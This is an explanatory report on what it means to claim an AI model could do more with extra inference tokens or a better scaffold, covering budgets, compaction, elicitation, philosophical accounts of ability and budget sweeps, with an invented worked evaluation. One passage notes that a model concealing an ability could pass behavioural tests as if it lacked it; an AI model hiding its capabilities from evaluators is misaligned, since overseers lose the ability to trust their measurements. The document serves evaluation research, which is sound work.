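# Evidence for claims that an AI model could do more with extra inference or better scaffolding

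## What it means to say a model could do more

An evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do. Evaluators collect a set of tasks, such as programming jobs, mathematics problems or simulated break-ins to a computer network, let the model work on them, and report how many it solved. Most of these models are large language models, which learn to read and write text by training on vast amounts of it. Early tests resembled written exams, in which the model gave one answer to each question. Many newer tests give the model a computer to work on, and a single task can take hundreds of steps.

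For tasks of that length, the evaluator has to decide how long the model may work and which tools it gets, and both choices affect the score. Reports of failure therefore often include the caveat that the model could do better with more time or better tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, describes its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and adds that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or different software around the model could bring out more than the testers saw. OpenAI used almost the same sentence in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini. The wording is standard, so a reader cannot tell from it whether anyone found signs of untapped ability in Astra in particular.

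This report calls such a statement an extension claim, meaning a claim that a given model could do more with extra inference or a better scaffold while its weights stay the same. Weights are the numbers that training sets inside the model, inference is the work the model does after training, and a scaffold is the software around the model. OpenAI's list also includes fine-tuning, which changes the weights, so that part of OpenAI's sentence is not an extension claim.

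### The parts of an evaluation

Language models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token and a rare word may be several. Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task, and evaluators usually count it in tokens.

A run, or trajectory, is one complete attempt by a model at one task. If the task is to fix a faulty program, the run includes everything from reading the files to editing them, testing the result and submitting it. The evaluator should grade what the model achieved, not the model's account of it. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent reports that it has reserved a flight, and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

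The token budget is the most tokens a run may use, counting input, output and the model's written reasoning. Input takes a large share because the model normally rereads the history of the run at every step. With 100,000 tokens of history, twenty steps use 2 million tokens even if the model writes almost nothing. There is no standard budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used limits from 5 million tokens per run, for hard academic questions, to 100 million, for a simulated network attack. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, an early scaffold allowed 100,000 tokens, later practice was to allow 1 million, and McFadyen and colleagues allowed 10 million.

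The context window is a separate limit on the number of tokens a model can read in a single request. Every instruction, command and result in the history counts against it. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* explains that once a request no longer fits, the model provider rejects it and the session stalls. A run close to the limit therefore needs to shed old material, however much of its token budget is left. The usual method is context compaction, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes as summarising a conversation that is close to the limit and starting a new window from the summary. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compaction starts by default when the input reaches 90 per cent of the window, according to AISI's *Compaction*. Some of Inspect's compaction methods write a summary, and others delete old messages.

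Compaction can lose details that matter later. OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-6 Astra*, acknowledges that each round may drop the reason a fix failed, and a model without that detail may well try the same fix again. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can instead keep notes across context windows and search older windows.

A tool is anything the model can call on to act or look something up, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or a web browser. The scaffold supplies the tools, along with memory, prompts and a loop of actions. In the program repair above, the model only writes a command as text. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which Anthropic defines as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A scaffold is also called a harness, which can be confusing because an "evaluation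 harness" is the infrastructure that hands out the tasks and grades the results.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance on a task. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some common techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools, choosing the best of several candidate answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. Much elicitation is simpler. For example, an evaluator might notice that the model submits its repairs without testing them, add a line to the prompt telling it to test first, and run the tasks again.

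### An invented evaluation

Suppose that, in a hypothetical evaluation, a model attempts 40 programming tasks 5 times each, and automatic tests mark each of the 200 runs as a pass or a fail. Each run has a budget of 2 million tokens and a scaffold with a command line, a file viewer and compaction. Forty runs pass, spread over 10 tasks. The evaluator reports a success rate of 20 per cent and writes that the model "could solve more with a larger budget or better tools".

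The model passed 40 of its 50 runs on the 10 tasks where it had any success, and none of its 150 runs on the other 30 tasks. So 10 of the 160 failures are on tasks the model can evidently do, and 150 are on tasks it has never done. If a larger budget turned those 10 failures into passes and changed nothing else, the success rate would rise from 20 to 25 per cent, but the model would still have solved 10 tasks. The evaluator's sentence would then be true if "more" means more successful runs, but false if it means more tasks. Results on the other 30 tasks would show whether the model can do work it has not yet done.

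The sentence is imprecise in other ways too. The evaluator names no budget, so a rerun at 20 million tokens with no new successes would not refute the claim; someone could always propose 200 million. The "or" means that either remedy is enough, but a rerun that changes both would not show which one worked. And "could" may mean anything from a bare possibility to a firm prediction.

### Scores as lower bounds

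The idea that a score is a lower bound is correct, and it is also weaker than it sounds. Write *c* for a set of conditions (a budget and a scaffold), and *s*(*c*) for the model's true success rate under those conditions. Let *C* be all the conditions that someone might reasonably try, including *c*₀, the ones the evaluator did try. The best the model can do is then

$$S = \max_{c \in C} s(c) \geq s(c_0).$$

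This follows from the definition of a maximum and needs no experiment. But the best possible rate can equal the tested rate, if nothing in *C* works better than the tested conditions. In the invented evaluation, a lower bound of 20 per cent is consistent with a best possible rate of 20 per cent or 90 per cent. A lower bound shows that any error is an underestimate, but not how large the error is. The evaluator needs separate evidence to claim that the best possible rate is more than 20 per cent.

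A model's measured score sometimes seems to be a tight lower bound, at least with respect to extra tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the report of a joint testing exercise, simulated a range of token limits for a model it calls Model E on Cybench, a set of security challenges. Much larger budgets brought only a negligible improvement. A different scaffold might still have helped Model E, but calling a score a lower bound does not imply that more tokens would raise it.

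The inequality applies to the best of the available conditions, not to each one, so a different scaffold can produce a lower score. McFadyen and colleagues cite work in which longer runs made performance worse. Also, 40 passes out of 200 is a sample. The same test on another day might give 37 or 43, so the measured rate can be slightly above the true one. We can be more confident that the model can solve those 10 tasks, provided the passes are genuine.

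Failures are harder to interpret than successes. Philosophers and evaluators distinguish competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it on a particular occasion), and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws the usual conclusion that a failed performance does not prove the competence absent. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) goes further and argues on theoretical grounds that behavioural tests give no upper bound on a model's abilities unless the model cooperates, because a model that conceals an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it. Neither argument is evidence that a particular model could do more, since both apply equally to a model already at the limit of its abilities.

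In practice, evaluators want some kind of upper bound on what a model can do, and they try to get one by working hard to make the model perform well. A forum post, *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, describes how a developer may have a team of testers stand in for a user who wants to get dangerous work out of a model. If skilled testers try hard and get little, the developer can argue that outsiders would not get much more. The strength of that argument depends on how hard the testers tried, which a reader cannot tell from the score.

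### Three causes of failure

Whether an extension claim is true of a given task depends on why the model failed it. On one task in the invented evaluation, the model has found the fault and is halfway through a correct repair when it reaches its budget of 2 million tokens. On another, the model never sees the faulty line because the file viewer cuts long files short. The scaffold caused this failure, and a budget ten times larger might not help. On a third task, the model has every relevant file in view and more than a million tokens left, but it submits a repair based on a misunderstanding of the algorithm. It makes the same mistake in all 5 runs, which suggests that it could not do the task.

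In real transcripts, the cause of a failure is usually harder to identify. A run that ends at the token limit may have been close to a solution, or it may have spent the last million tokens repeating itself, and the log records the same reason for stopping. One cause can also look like another. If compaction drops the note about a failed fix, the model repeats the work and exhausts its budget, so a defect in the scaffold looks like a shortage of tokens. The number of runs that hit the limit is therefore a poor guide to the number that more tokens would have saved. It is just as easy to blame the model wrongly. McFadyen and colleagues point out that when extra budget brings no gain, more computation may not help, or the apparent limit may come from a cap on the number of steps, a timeout or poor handling of the context.

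Refusals need separate treatment because a model that declines a task has not attempted it. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its biology tests to get a cautious upper estimate. On one set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63 to 90 per cent, above the expert baseline of 80. The adjustment covers only the answers Astra withheld and does not measure what a longer run or a better scaffold would add.

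Showing that the hypothetical evaluator is right would require at least rerunning the 30 unsolved tasks with one thing changed, either the budget or a named tool. The model would then have to pass a task that it still fails when given the same number of fresh runs under the old conditions. Without those fresh runs, a new pass might be luck. The original 200 runs can't replace this comparison, though their transcripts may suggest which change to try.

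### Who relies on the claim

Developers use evaluations to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, a level of ability at which stricter safeguards apply. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level in cybersecurity and at High in biology and chemistry, and judged that it does not reach High in AI self-improvement. The lower-bound caveat applies to all of these findings, but it matters less for cybersecurity, where Astra is already at the top level, than for self-improvement, where a better scaffold might in principle overturn the finding that the model falls short of High.

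Government institutes have a similar worry about what a skilled or malicious user could get out of models built by others. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold. Forecasters use the same test results. Many of them follow a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which its success rate falls below one half. AISI warns that testing with too small a token budget makes the horizon look too short.

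Buyers rely on these results too, and the US standards agency NIST names procurers among the readers of its work on measuring model performance. If a result underestimates a model, they may reject a useful product. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) imagine a clinician who reads that language models fail at diagnosis and reasonably believes it, when the study had tested one small model with its reasoning mode off, no tools and no web search. They argue that a claim about a model's ability that leaves out the set-up is really a claim about a testing configuration.

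A false extension claim can also do harm. A developer may restrict a model that posed no danger, a forecaster may predict growth that never comes, and a hospital may buy a system because of a future scaffold that turns out not to help. Checking the claim costs money too, though often less than expected. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a 50-million-token limit, so all 200 runs of the invented evaluation would cost about $2,000 at that price. That is very little for a developer close to a safety threshold. A buyer who has to pay for such runs every day, including those where the model repeats itself without making progress, will first want to know whether the extra tokens help it solve any more tasks.

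## Stating which kind of possibility is meant

The hypothetical evaluator wrote that the model "could solve more with a larger budget or better tools". "Could" has at least five readings in this sentence, and evidence for one may be worthless for another. "Can" is ambiguous in everyday English too. In *Agents' Abilities*, a philosophical study of what it takes to be able to do something, Jaster (2020) contrasts "Ann cannot be the murderer", which concerns what the evidence leaves open, with "Jane can cook", which concerns a skill.

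Let *s*(*t*, *c*) be the probability that a fresh run on task *t* succeeds under conditions *c*, where *c* consists of a budget and a scaffold, as before.

### Five readings of "could"

On the epistemic reading, the evaluator means that nothing they know rules out more successes. This is the easiest version to defend, especially for an evaluator who has tested nothing, because careful tests tend to rule possibilities out. Developers make this kind of claim when they say they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability. Such claims describe the state of the evidence, so two evaluators with different evidence can both be right.

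Bare possibility means that some run would succeed. For that, *s*(*t*, *c*) only has to be above zero for some *c*.

An ability claim is much stronger. The model must succeed reliably under conditions that the speaker can state, so *s*(*t*, *c*) has to reach some threshold *r*. How high *r* should be depends on the purpose. In one of Jaster's examples, a poor driver can truthfully say that she can drive when someone needs a car moved across an empty car park, but that she can't when the car has to cross a crowded city. A success rate of 20 per cent may be enough for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but too low for a company that wants repairs it doesn't have to check. Jaster also separates reliability from the quality of performance. Pass-or-fail tests mostly measure reliability, since they count an ugly repair that passes the same as an elegant one.

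Practical possibility depends on whether a particular actor can create the necessary conditions. The actor may lack the money to do so, or enough control over the model. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin note in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a person using a commercial model through a web application can usually change only the prompt, because the developer fixes everything else. They also distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it. For example, a model might be unable to write malware by itself, while inexperienced programmers can write it with the model's help.

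The remaining reading concerns acquired ability, meaning what the model could do after further training. Someone who has never studied Mandarin could speak it after years of lessons, but she can't speak it now. Harding and Sharadin count a model with further training as a different model, so a claim about acquired ability is not an extension claim. They do allow the indirect inference that if a very small amount of fine-tuning brings out an ability, the original model probably already had it. Instructions in a prompt differ from further training because a model can use them during a run without any change to its weights.

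A single claim can combine these readings. Most lower-bound caveats apply an epistemic "could" to an ability, so they mean "for all we know, the model would succeed reliably with more tokens". A reader who overlooks "for all we know" will mistake the caveat for a prediction that the model would succeed.

### Why a lucky success is not enough

The trouble with bare possibility is that it is nearly always true. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and τ is a positive setting called the temperature, the probability of that token is

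$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token has a nonzero probability. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so it is also above zero, though it may be tiny. Any string that fits in the budget could therefore appear, including a correct repair for each of the 30 programs that the invented model never fixed.

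Some sampling methods are an exception because they discard all but the most likely tokens, or always take the single most likely one, so certain strings cannot appear at all. But the sampling method is a setting, and an evaluator who is allowed to vary the conditions can switch to one that allows every token.

Harding and Sharadin show how weak this kind of possibility is by imagining a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM could write anything a real model writes. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a program repair takes exactly 10 of them, UNIFORM would produce the repair about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. It is virtually certain to succeed with unlimited attempts, but it still cannot fix programs in any sense that would interest a user.

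Philosophers since Anthony Kenny have used darts to discuss ability. A hopeless player may hit the bullseye once by luck and still lack the ability to hit it. Santorio observes in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* that we might say a beginner "can" hit the bullseye on her next throw, since beginners are sometimes lucky, but it would be odd to say she is "able to" for that reason. He explains the difference by what causes the hit. An expert's intention to throw is sufficient for a hit when the circumstances are favourable, with no gust of wind and nobody pushing her, while a beginner's result also depends on chance.

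Santorio thinks it is also wrong to tell a bad darts player that she is not able to hit the bull on this throw, because she might hit it by luck. A model that passes once in 200 runs is in much the same position. Both "it can do the task" and "it cannot" are too strong, so the evaluator does better to report the rate.

Harding and Sharadin accept that for a harmful ability, such as producing hate speech, we may be concerned if the model shows it in any situation. That is a reason to set *r* low, but not at zero, since an attacker has to find the successful run within a limited number of attempts.

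### The missing racket

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player at the service line with a racket and a ball. Nothing prevents her from serving, so she has the specific ability to serve. A similar player who is miles from a court and has no racket lacks the specific ability, but she still has the general ability because she has trained and served many times before.

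A score comes from runs under one budget and one scaffold, so it is evidence of specific ability. People who make extension claims usually want to credit the model with a general ability that those conditions kept it from using. In the invented evaluation, the model may be good at repairing the kind of fault that the file viewer did not show it in a long file.

A model without a tool is most like a tennis player without a racket when the tool gives access and leaves the skilled work to the model, as a viewer that shows whole files would. Even then, we have less evidence of the model's ability. We credit the stranded player with the ability to serve because she has served before, but nobody has seen the invented model repair a fault in a long file. The model could instead be like someone who has no racket and has never played tennis. Until someone supplies the viewer and reruns the task, the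 claim that the model only lacked the tool is a guess.

The comparison to a racket becomes less apt as the tool does more, because a racket does not decide where the ball goes. A debugging tool that finds the faulty line and proposes a correction comes closer to doing the task for the model. If the model passes with that help, it is unclear whether the gain should be credited to the model at all.

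A general ability can also be limited to specific conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Simon Kittle's distinction between global abilities, which people can exercise in a wide range of circumstances, and local ones, which they can exercise only in a narrow range. A player who can serve only in still air on a well-kept court has a local ability, and she has it even when she is at home in bed. Similarly, a model may repair programs only with one carefully tuned prompt. Its evaluator has found a real ability, but a company with different code and a different prompt may not see it at all.

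### What it means for a model to try

One of the most influential accounts of ability is the conditional analysis, which has roots in Hume: a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to machine learning. Roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and they do not assume that a model has intentions. In full, their definition is that a model *M* has a capability if there is some set of background conditions *B* such that, reliably across the relevant queries *q*,

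$$\text{Try}(M,q,B) \Rightarrow \text{Success}(M,q,B).$$

A query is a test item, such as one faulty program, and the evaluator has to say in advance what counts as success on it. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its architecture and parameters, which together define the function that turns a list of tokens into scores for the next token. They treat everything else that shapes the output as a background condition, including how the software splits text into tokens, the sampling method, the prompt and the scaffold.

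A model counts as trying to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for this, in which the output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, but not when the change is irrelevant. Suppose a user asks for the sum of 23 and 34 and the model answers 57. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and rewording the question should not. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything also gets the sum right, but it still answers 57 when the numbers change, so it was not trying to add. Trying doesn't require success, so a model that consistently adds badly may pass the test while getting most of its sums wrong.

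For a programming task, the evaluator could move the bug to another function and check whether the model's fix moves with it, then rename a few variables and check whether the fix still does the same thing. The evaluator has to compare what the fixes do over several runs, because the text of a long answer varies even when the input is identical. A run that reaches its token limit without submitting anything is harder to classify, and the evaluator would have to look at the commands the model issued.

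Harding and Sharadin don't set a fixed success rate for reliability. They require success across a range of suitable queries and let the threshold vary with the capability. Under their protocol, the evaluator runs many queries under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail a pre-registered test for trying, and measures the success rate among the rest. They warn against drawing conclusions when the model tries on only a narrow range of queries. The warning is needed because discarding outputs can easily hide failures. An evaluator who dismissed all 150 runs on the 30 unsolved tasks as "not trying" would make a mediocre model look excellent, with 40 passes out of the remaining 50 runs.

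Separating trying from succeeding does help in choosing a remedy. Let *q* now be the share of runs in which the model tries, *a* its success rate when it tries, and *g* its rate of accidental success when it doesn't. The overall success rate is then

$$s = qa + (1-q)g.$$

Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt mainly raise *q*, because they show the model which task the user wants, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raises *a*. Extra tokens should also mostly raise *a*, because they give a run that is already on the right track more room to finish. Suppose a model tries the task in 25 per cent of its runs (*q*), succeeds in 80 per cent of those (*a*), and never succeeds by accident, so it scores 20 per cent. Raising *a* to 100 per cent would bring the score only to 25 per cent, but doubling *q* would bring it to 40 per cent. An evaluator who knew only the score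 might easily spend money on extra tokens when getting the model to try more often would help more.

### Budgets and scaffolds as background conditions

Whether a tenfold budget reveals the same ability or tests a different one depends on what the evaluator claimed. Jaster takes from the legal philosopher Honoré the example of a typist who says that she can type sixty words a minute. Giving her two minutes to type sixty words would not test that claim, because the time limit is part of it. Likewise, a rerun at 20 million tokens does not test the claim that a model can repair programs within 2 million. If the claim is only that the model can repair programs, the token limit was a condition of the test. Harding and Sharadin use the example of a man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries, and they list how long he may look at each vase among the background conditions, along with the lighting in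 the room.

Scaffolds are harder to classify. Harding and Sharadin generally treat scaffolding as background, but they think a very complex scaffold, such as one that chains many model calls together, may amount to a new model. Under their rule, any feature that stays fixed across all evaluations of a model counts as part of the model. Oddly, this means that if every evaluator gave a model the same command line, the command line would be part of the model until one evaluator removed it.

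Harding and Sharadin accept that where to draw the boundary is largely a matter of convention. For extension claims, I do not think the choice matters much as long as the evaluator is consistent. An evaluator who attributes a failure to the scaffold has treated the scaffold as background. A later success with a new scaffold is then what the model does under new conditions, and the report should name those conditions.

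### Masks and other objections

A swimmer with cramp would fail if she tried to swim, but she has not lost the ability to swim. Philosophers call the cramp a mask, and masks are a standard objection to the conditional analysis. One reply is to add a clause, so that the analysis says she would swim if she tried *and nothing interfered*. Jaster finds two faults with this. First, endlessly many things might interfere, so nobody can list them all, and if "interference" just means whatever causes failure, the clause makes the analysis trivial. Second, two darts players may each hit the bullseye in seven throws out of ten but be put off by different things. They seem to have the same ability, but a clause that named the obstacles would imply that their abilities differ.

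The objection about triviality applies to evaluations. Nobody can refute the claim "The model could repair these programs if nothing in the scaffold got in its way", because the speaker can blame any failure on an undiscovered obstacle. But someone can test the claim "The model could repair this program if the viewer showed line 900" by making the viewer show that line and running the model again.

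Harding and Sharadin avoid the extra clause by requiring only that there is some set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds when it tries. A mask in the tested conditions then doesn't remove the ability. In their example, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to produce harmful text, although the filtered system can't produce any. However, an evaluator might search for conditions that supply the answer, such as a prompt that contains the correct repair. The test for trying should catch this, because a model that is only copying would submit the same repair after the evaluator had moved the fault.

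Masks can also make the statistics misleading. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of capability only given a theory of how capability produces scores. One theory they describe comes from educational testing. A person with all the skills for a question still gets it wrong with some "slip" probability, and a person without them gets it right with some "guess" probability. In the invented evaluation, 40 passes in 50 runs on the solved tasks suggest a slip probability of about 0.2. If the model also had the skills for one of the other tasks and slipped at the same rate, it would fail five times in a row with probability 0.2⁵, or roughly 1 in 3,000, so five failures look like overwhelming evidence that it lacks the skills.

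But the calculation assumes that the five runs fail independently, and Jo and Wilson stress that AI systems' errors are often systematic and vary with phrasing, sampling settings and context. If the viewer hides the same line every time, a model with every skill the task needs would fail every time, and five failures would be little more evidence than one.

Another objection is that people sometimes fail at things they are able to do. A good golfer who misses an easy putt did try, so it is false that she would have made it if she tried, yet she surely had the ability. One reply is that the simple conditional describes only her specific ability at that moment. In her own theory, Jaster drops the single conditional and holds that an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. Evaluators do something similar when they use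 a success rate, and Harding and Sharadin use the word "reliably" for the same purpose. Other philosophers treat abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass, but Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, find that some of the old problems return.

I find one objection to extension claims the most troublesome, which is that an agent may be unable to try. A patient in a coma cannot raise her arm, yet it may still be true that she would raise it if she intended to, because she could form that intention only if she were no longer in a coma. Harding and Sharadin see a parallel with a model whose training has made it completely unwilling to attempt some task. They borrow a condition from recent work on human ability, that some action must be practically available to the agent such that, if she tried it, she would succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy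 notes that the original version leaves "practically available" unexplained. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by how likely the model is to take the action. This gives evaluators something to measure, but it leaves open how likely the action must be to count as available.

Suppose the invented model would repair a certain program if it tested its work, but in every run it submits its first draft with a million tokens unused. "It would succeed if it kept going" may well be true, but a larger budget won't help, because the model doesn't use the budget it has. It might succeed if a scaffold sent the draft back with an instruction to test it.

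### One scaffold for every task

The order of the words "some" and "every" makes a large difference to an extension claim. For a set of tasks *T*, compare

$$\forall t \in T\ \exists c:\ s(t,c) \geq r \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists c\ \forall t \in T:\ s(t,c) \geq r.$$

The formula on the left means that for each task some scaffold works, whereas the one on the right means that a single scaffold works for all the tasks. The right-hand claim implies the left-hand one, but not the other way round.

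Suppose that the hypothetical evaluator tries three new scaffolds on the 30 unsolved tasks, and that each reliably solves 4 of them, with no overlap. At least one scaffold then works for each of 12 tasks, but a company that installs one of them gains only 4 and may lose some of the 10 tasks that the old scaffold could handle. Telling that company "Better scaffolding lets the model solve 12 more tasks" would mislead it. Harding and Sharadin's definition is stricter, since it requires a single set of background conditions to work across the queries. They want evaluators to use different conditions for different models when comparing them, but that is separate from changing the conditions for every task.

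The stronger claim sometimes follows from the weaker one. A program could run all three scaffolds and submit whichever repair passed the project's own tests. If those tests can identify the correct repair, the program would be a single scaffold that solves all 12 tasks, using about three times as much inference. Without such a check, someone has to know beforehand which scaffold suits which task, and the evaluator learned that only from the grades.

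Kenny also uses a darts player to illustrate this problem, whom Santorio calls Clem. She always hits the board but can't control where. She is able to hit the top half or the bottom half, but she is not able to hit the top half, nor is she able to hit the bottom half. Similarly, an AI agent might break into a simulated network in nine runs out of ten, using one of two weak points in about half of those runs and the other in the rest. It can reliably break in, but it has not shown that it can reliably exploit either weak point, so a defender who closes one can't tell from these runs how often the agent would still succeed.

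### A template for the claim

An evaluator can settle most of this in one sentence with seven blanks:

*With its weights unchanged, [model] would pass at least [success rate] of its runs on each of [task set], given [budget] and [scaffold], which [actor] could provide at [cost].*

The hypothetical evaluator's "or" joins two claims, so it takes two versions of the sentence. All the entries below are invented, including the prices.

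| Blank | Claim about the budget | Claim about the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version already tested | The version already tested |
| Task set | At least 6 of the 30 unsolved tasks | At least 6 of the 30 unsolved tasks |
| Budget | 20 million tokens per run | 2 million tokens per run, as before |
| Scaffold | Command line, file viewer and compaction, as before | The same, but with a viewer that shows whole files |
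| Success rate | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Actor | A software company with paid access | A software company with paid access |
| Cost | Up to $5 per run | Up to $1 per run |

Either claim could now turn out to be false. Extra passes on the 10 tasks the model already solves would not make the budget claim true, nor would a single lucky pass on each of 6 new tasks or a success at 200 million tokens. An evaluator who has only the original 200 runs and cannot honestly put a number in the success-rate row can use "could" only in the epistemic sense.

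People most often leave out the last two rows, which can change the decision. At $5 per run and a success rate of one half, the company pays about $10 for each repair on those tasks, plus the cost of telling good repairs from bad ones. For a developer worried about misuse, the relevant actor may be a criminal group that would pay $1,000 for a success, even if only one run in twenty succeeds. The developer would then enter 5 per cent in the success-rate row and allow up to $50 per run, and a model that fails the company's version of the claim may pass this one.

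## Testing whether more tokens help

An evaluator can test the template's claim about the budget by rerunning the same tasks with a much higher token limit and recording when each success occurs (a budget sweep).

### Running the sweep

The model, the tasks and the scaffold must stay the same throughout. The model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it writes before each action, should also stay the same. Otherwise "more tokens" could mean longer thinking at each step, more steps, or both. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call to the model, whatever the budget for the whole run. Limits on steps and time should also be generous, or they will end runs that still have tokens left.

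The token budgets tested should span at least one or two powers of ten. In a March 2026 study of large budgets by AISI and the security company Irregular, success rates in AISI's tests rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. At that rate, going from 2 million to 3 million tokens brings little more than half the gain of one doubling, which random variation could easily hide. At very large budgets, gains may be slower than logarithmic. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that their solutions kept improving, but each tenfold increase eventually brought a smaller gain than the one before.

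An evaluator can use a single run with a limit of 50 million tokens to find the result at any lower limit, as long as the log records the token count at which the run first succeeded. If that count is 7 million, the run is a failure at 2 million and a success at 10 million. This assumes that the limit doesn't affect what the model does before reaching it. That may be false if the scaffold shows the model how many tokens it has left, because a model close to its limit might hurry or give up.

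Each task also needs several independent runs, since one run cannot separate a task the model usually solves from one it solved by luck.

### The success curve and its slope

For run *i*, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the run ever succeeds and 0 if it does not, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens it has used when it first succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues give the run credit from that point on:

$$S_i(t) = s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t), \qquad S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(t).$$

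The symbol **1**(κᵢ ≤ *t*) equals 1 when κᵢ ≤ *t* and 0 otherwise. The cumulative success curve, *S*(*t*), is the share of all *N* runs that succeed within *t* tokens.

When a run reaches the limit without succeeding, *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats its time to success as censored, as in survival statistics. The evaluator knows only that success would have taken longer than the limit, if it had come at all. Averaging token counts over only the successful runs would make the tasks seem to need fewer tokens than they do. The success curve avoids this mistake because its denominator includes the failed runs.

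Suppose the hypothetical evaluator makes 200 new runs with a limit of 50 million tokens and changes nothing else. As before, 40 runs pass within 2 million tokens, all on the same 10 tasks. The later passes, also invented, are as follows.

| Tokens used per run | Runs passed (of 200) | Success rate | Passes on the 10 tasks solved before (of 50) | Passes on the other 30 tasks (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
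| 2 million | 40 | 20% | 40 | 0 |
| 10 million | 54 | 27% | 46 | 8 |
| 25 million | 62 | 31% | 48 | 14 |
| 50 million | 66 | 33% | 48 | 18 |

A fair comparison needs fresh runs under the old conditions, and the first 2 million tokens of these runs serve that purpose. The model has now had ten attempts at each of the 30 harder tasks within 2 million tokens and has passed none of them. The 18 passes that came later are therefore unlikely to be due to luck.

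To measure whether a curve is still rising where the test ends, McFadyen and colleagues take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and convert it into percentage points per tenfold increase:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{S(\text{cap}) - S(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

In the invented sweep, the success rate rises from 31 to 33 per cent between 25 and 50 million tokens. Dividing those 2 points by log10(50/25), which is about 0.301, gives an end slope of about 6.6 points per tenfold increase in tokens. The slope between 2 and 10 million tokens was 10 points per tenfold increase, so the curve has begun to flatten. The end slope is still well above 1 point, the level below which McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak.

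### Gains on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind, covering up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, attempted five benchmarks using the same scaffold. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro test software work, FrontierMath tests mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam contains expert academic questions, and HealthBench grades answers to medical conversations against doctors' criteria. Each model made five runs per task with feedback on whether its submitted answers were right, and five without. Data for the other two benchmarks came from AISI's earlier cybersecurity work.

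The table compares the score at the largest budget in common use with the score at the study's limit. The first three columns of figures come from McFadyen and colleagues, and the last is calculated from those figures.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
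| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The margin is ±11.0 points for the gain on FrontierMath and ±10.4 points for the gain on Humanity's Last Exam.

TerminalBench seems to have headroom beyond typical budgets, although McFadyen and colleagues conclude from the raw gains that the two software benchmarks have little. Its score rose by 1.3 points when the budget grew by only 37 per cent, which is nearly as steep as the rise on FrontierMath (last column). All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. HealthBench is a much better example of a benchmark where more tokens don't help, since a budget 600 times larger added almost nothing.

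AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post that draws on the same research, reports a gain of about 25 per cent on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. This is larger than the earlier gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points mostly because the baselines differ. The July post starts at 1 million tokens, near the bottom of the range that published tests allow, while the smaller figures start at the top of that range.

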